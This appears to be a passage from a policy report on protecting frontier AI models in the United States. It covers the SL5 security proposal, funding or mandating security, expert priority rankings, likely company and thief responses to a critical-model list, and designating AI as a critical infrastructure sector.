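In early December the NSA urged agencies with national security systems to upgrade their encryption, after AI companies disclosed discoveries that could weaken existing encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that Anthropic had found a method that future quantum computers could use even against encryption designed to resist them. The NSA and two other government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but CBS News points out that thieves might steal such methods from the companies that discover them. A list that covered only model weights would not address this risk, because a code-breaking method could be worth stealing whichever model found it.

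### What SL5 would take

Nevo proposes a national effort over two to three years, led by the National Security Council and the White House science office. Its purpose would be to give the government the option of SL5 security, not to require developers to use it immediately. The work would cover five areas:

- **Software.** A leading developer's code can run to billions of lines. The NSA would share ways to audit it, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA would develop tools to prove mathematically that important programs behave as intended.
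- **Hardware.** The government would help chip companies adopt tamper-resistant designs, and map supply chains from the factory to the data centre.
- **Staff.** Officials would develop checks for people with access to sensitive systems. These might require exceptions to employment law, for which Nevo cites the nuclear industry as a precedent.
- **Buildings.** The government would first test small secure sites that can run models but not train them. It would then build full-scale data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.
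- **Testing and intelligence.** The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' login details. Intelligence agencies would also share warnings with companies.

The small sites could take in models that turn out to be critical only after training. A critical model list would be most useful here, because officials would have to choose which models to house if a site had room for only two. A model's lead may last only a few months, but a secure site takes years to plan and build, so the government would have to start building before it knew which models would need the space. These sites would suit unreleased models best, because those don't have to stay online.

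The proposal avoids slowing developers down, at least at first, but taxpayers might spend a great deal on buildings that developers never use.

### Paying for security or requiring it

Nevo gives two reasons why companies will not buy enough security on their own. The first is that they bear only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose stealing a model would cost its developer $1 billion and everyone else in the country $4 billion. A measure that cuts the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points would then save the developer $20 million a year on average, and the whole country $100 million. If the measure costs $60 million a year, the developer will reasonably decline it, even though the country would be $40 million a year better off. The second reason is that a developer may fall behind its rivals if it alone pays for extra security.

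A government can close this gap by paying for the measure or by requiring it. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American schemes that enforce security standards, including ones in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They also interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They found that a scheme leaves more gaps in security when it has weak leadership, poor requirements, too few checks or ineffective enforcement. They recommend matching the requirements to each company's risk and capacity.

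The study compares four approaches for AI:

| Approach | Who must meet the standards | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Developers that join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
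| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and no AI scheme has yet tested them.

Under the first approach, Congress would create a new institute in the Commerce Department. A developer would register its model and assess its risk. The institute would assign the model to a tier, review the developer's security plan and inspect its sites. It could also try to break into developers' systems and suspend the operations of developers that did not comply. The tiers would form something very like a critical model list, with duties for developers.

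NSPM-11's partnerships belong to the fourth approach. Mitch and colleagues expect this approach to improve security only in certain areas and only at companies that work with the government. They rate the second approach higher, but it would not cover a developer that could do without federal contracts, and it might not cover the university laboratory.

A government could combine these approaches by requiring listed developers to reach SL3 at their own expense, then offering help with SL4 and SL5, which depend on knowledge that companies can't buy. The requirement would also keep developers from cutting security spending in the expectation that the government would step in.

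### What practitioners rank first

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts and leaders in government, industry and civil society which improvements in AI security mattered most. The most important, in their ranking, was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Trusted channels for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports came second, and rules for what AI agents may do came third. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model's weights while the model is running, came fourth. Public-private partnerships came sixth, and a tamper-proof device for storing weights came eighth.

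The ranking by cost-effectiveness was quite different. An open collection of security tools and advice came first, followed by standards for the most demanding simulated attacks, then plans for responding to incidents. Information sharing came sixth, so it did well in both rankings, while the deterrence strategy was not in the top six. A government with little money might therefore begin with advice that every developer can use, before ranking any models.

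A list of critical models would make several of the ten most important priorities easier to carry out, although none of the ten is to work out which models matter most. For example, a government that threatens to retaliate for attacks on critical AI assets needs to know which assets the threat covers.

The rankings come from a small group of invited experts. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell simulated attacks, audits or software for overseeing agents, so they could profit if governments followed the advice. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations. Nevo was one of the senior authors, so the paper's support for the SL5 proposal is not fully independent.

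### How companies might respond

Nobody has yet observed how AI companies react to a list of this kind, so the evidence comes from similar schemes. That evidence is stronger for some reactions than for others.

Companies may seek a listing because they want government help or the prestige. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, says in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the space and cloud computing industries have both argued for critical infrastructure status. This suggests that official recognition is attractive, though it doesn't show whether companies want the help or the prestige. A secret list would offer less prestige, but a company could still hint to investors that it was listed.

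Companies may also avoid a listing because of the cost, the delay or the closer ties with government. Evidence for this comes from another field, where some American states refused to nominate sites for the infrastructure list partly because the work was too expensive. For AI, Mitch and colleagues predict that strict requirements will discourage developers from joining voluntary schemes.

Political risk could matter as much as expense. Breaking Defense reports that, under NSPM-11, a company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI can lose its contracts. The memorandum also creates a reserve of private-sector AI specialists to help the government when needed. Crowell & Moring asks whether taking part in the reserve will become an informal condition of doing business with the Pentagon. A developer could reasonably worry that security partnerships will become one too, even though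 the memorandum offers them only to "willing" companies.

Publishing a model's weights is an extreme way to avoid a listing. In August 2026 the White House told developers that it would exclude open-weight models from its voluntary testing programme, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). A protection list would also have to exclude them, because published weights no longer need protecting from theft. Few companies would give away a valuable product to escape some inspections, but strict duties might lead a developer that was already considering publication to go ahead, and nobody could reverse that decision.

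A list could also favour large companies over small ones. If listing brings free vetting and intelligence, unlisted competitors will have to pay for their own or do without. If it brings duties instead, small listed companies will find them harder to meet. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small firms. The size of either effect is unknown for AI. Officials could reduce the disadvantage to unlisted companies by giving general advice to every developer and reserving only scarce help, such as government attack teams, for those on the list.

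Thieves may respond too, by turning to unlisted models. Suppose stealing a listed model would do $10 billion of harm and stealing an unlisted one would do $6 billion. A thief who makes one attempt has a 30 percent chance of success against either, so it targets the listed model, and the expected harm is $3 billion. If extra protection cuts the chance of stealing the listed model to 10 percent, the expected harm falls to $1 billion. But the thief would now do better to target the unlisted model, where the expected harm is $1.8 billion. The protection still prevents $1.2 billion of expected harm, but not the $2 billion officials would have counted on.

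Cox's criticism of simple risk formulas supports this reasoning, but no known study has measured the effect for AI models. The effect could also occur inside a single company. If a developer secures its weights, a spy may instead try to recruit the researchers who know how to train the next model. Officials should therefore check what a thief would probably try next before spending the whole budget on the first entry on the list.

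### Designating AI as a sector

Some advocates want the United States to protect the AI industry as a whole. *The Invisible Backbone*, from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on the president to make AI the country's seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include models and their weights, data centres, chip design and manufacturing, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

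Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI meets the four tests CISA proposed for new sectors, because many industries rely on models from a few developers and a flaw in one model could spread widely. Under these tests, a sector's assets must perform common functions, and their disruption must cause debilitating harm. Existing rules must fail to manage the risks to the whole sector, and the sector must be likely to benefit from the coordination that a designation brings.

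Its evidence is weakest on debilitating harm. For instance, it cites a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees used AI at least several times a week. That shows AI is common in government offices, but not that the work would stop without it. The physical danger to data centres is better documented. CyberScoop reports that Iranian drones attacked Amazon-owned data centres within the past year.

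A designation can bring emergency help, security software and threat intelligence, often for free. It would also give the industry a lead agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants this to be CISA, which already looks after eight sectors. Hayden expects agencies to fight over the lead, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy and every agency would have to agree on which one leads. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, says the existing sectors differ greatly in how well they function.

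The Mercatus Center objected in early 2024 that the 16 critical infrastructure sectors are too broad to serve as a basis for AI regulation. The chemical sector includes perfume makers, and commercial facilities include casinos. Citing CISA's figures, the center said that three of the sectors make up over half of the American economy. It said officials drew the boundaries widely because they wanted companies to share information, and that rules built on those boundaries could apply to almost anything. This is a strong argument against using a new sector to decide which companies must reach SL4, but a much weaker one against a designation that only brings companies together and offers them advice.

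A new sector may not be necessary, since data centres already fall within the information technology sector. The Department of Homeland Security also launched a programme called ANCHOR-CI in July 2026. It allows CISA's director to add individual companies to existing sectors and quickly bring companies together to deal with new cyber threats. Kolasky considers it an open question whether the programme will work better than the confidential talks that the department ended in 2025.

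The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 and promised their operators more support against attacks and other emergencies. The designation did not rank the data centres or identify the models that ran in them. The Treasury still had to name, one by one, the technology companies that the financial sector depends on.

If the United States designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector, the lead agency would still need a list of models to decide whom to help first. The designation could improve that list, because the agency would have regular contact with developers and could ask them which products run on each model.

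But the list should also include models from outside the sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation defines the sector as organisations and facilities whose "primary purpose" is to develop or run AI systems. A university exists mainly for teaching and research, so its biology model might fall outside the sector even if stealing it would help a weapons programme more than stealing most commercial chatbots would.
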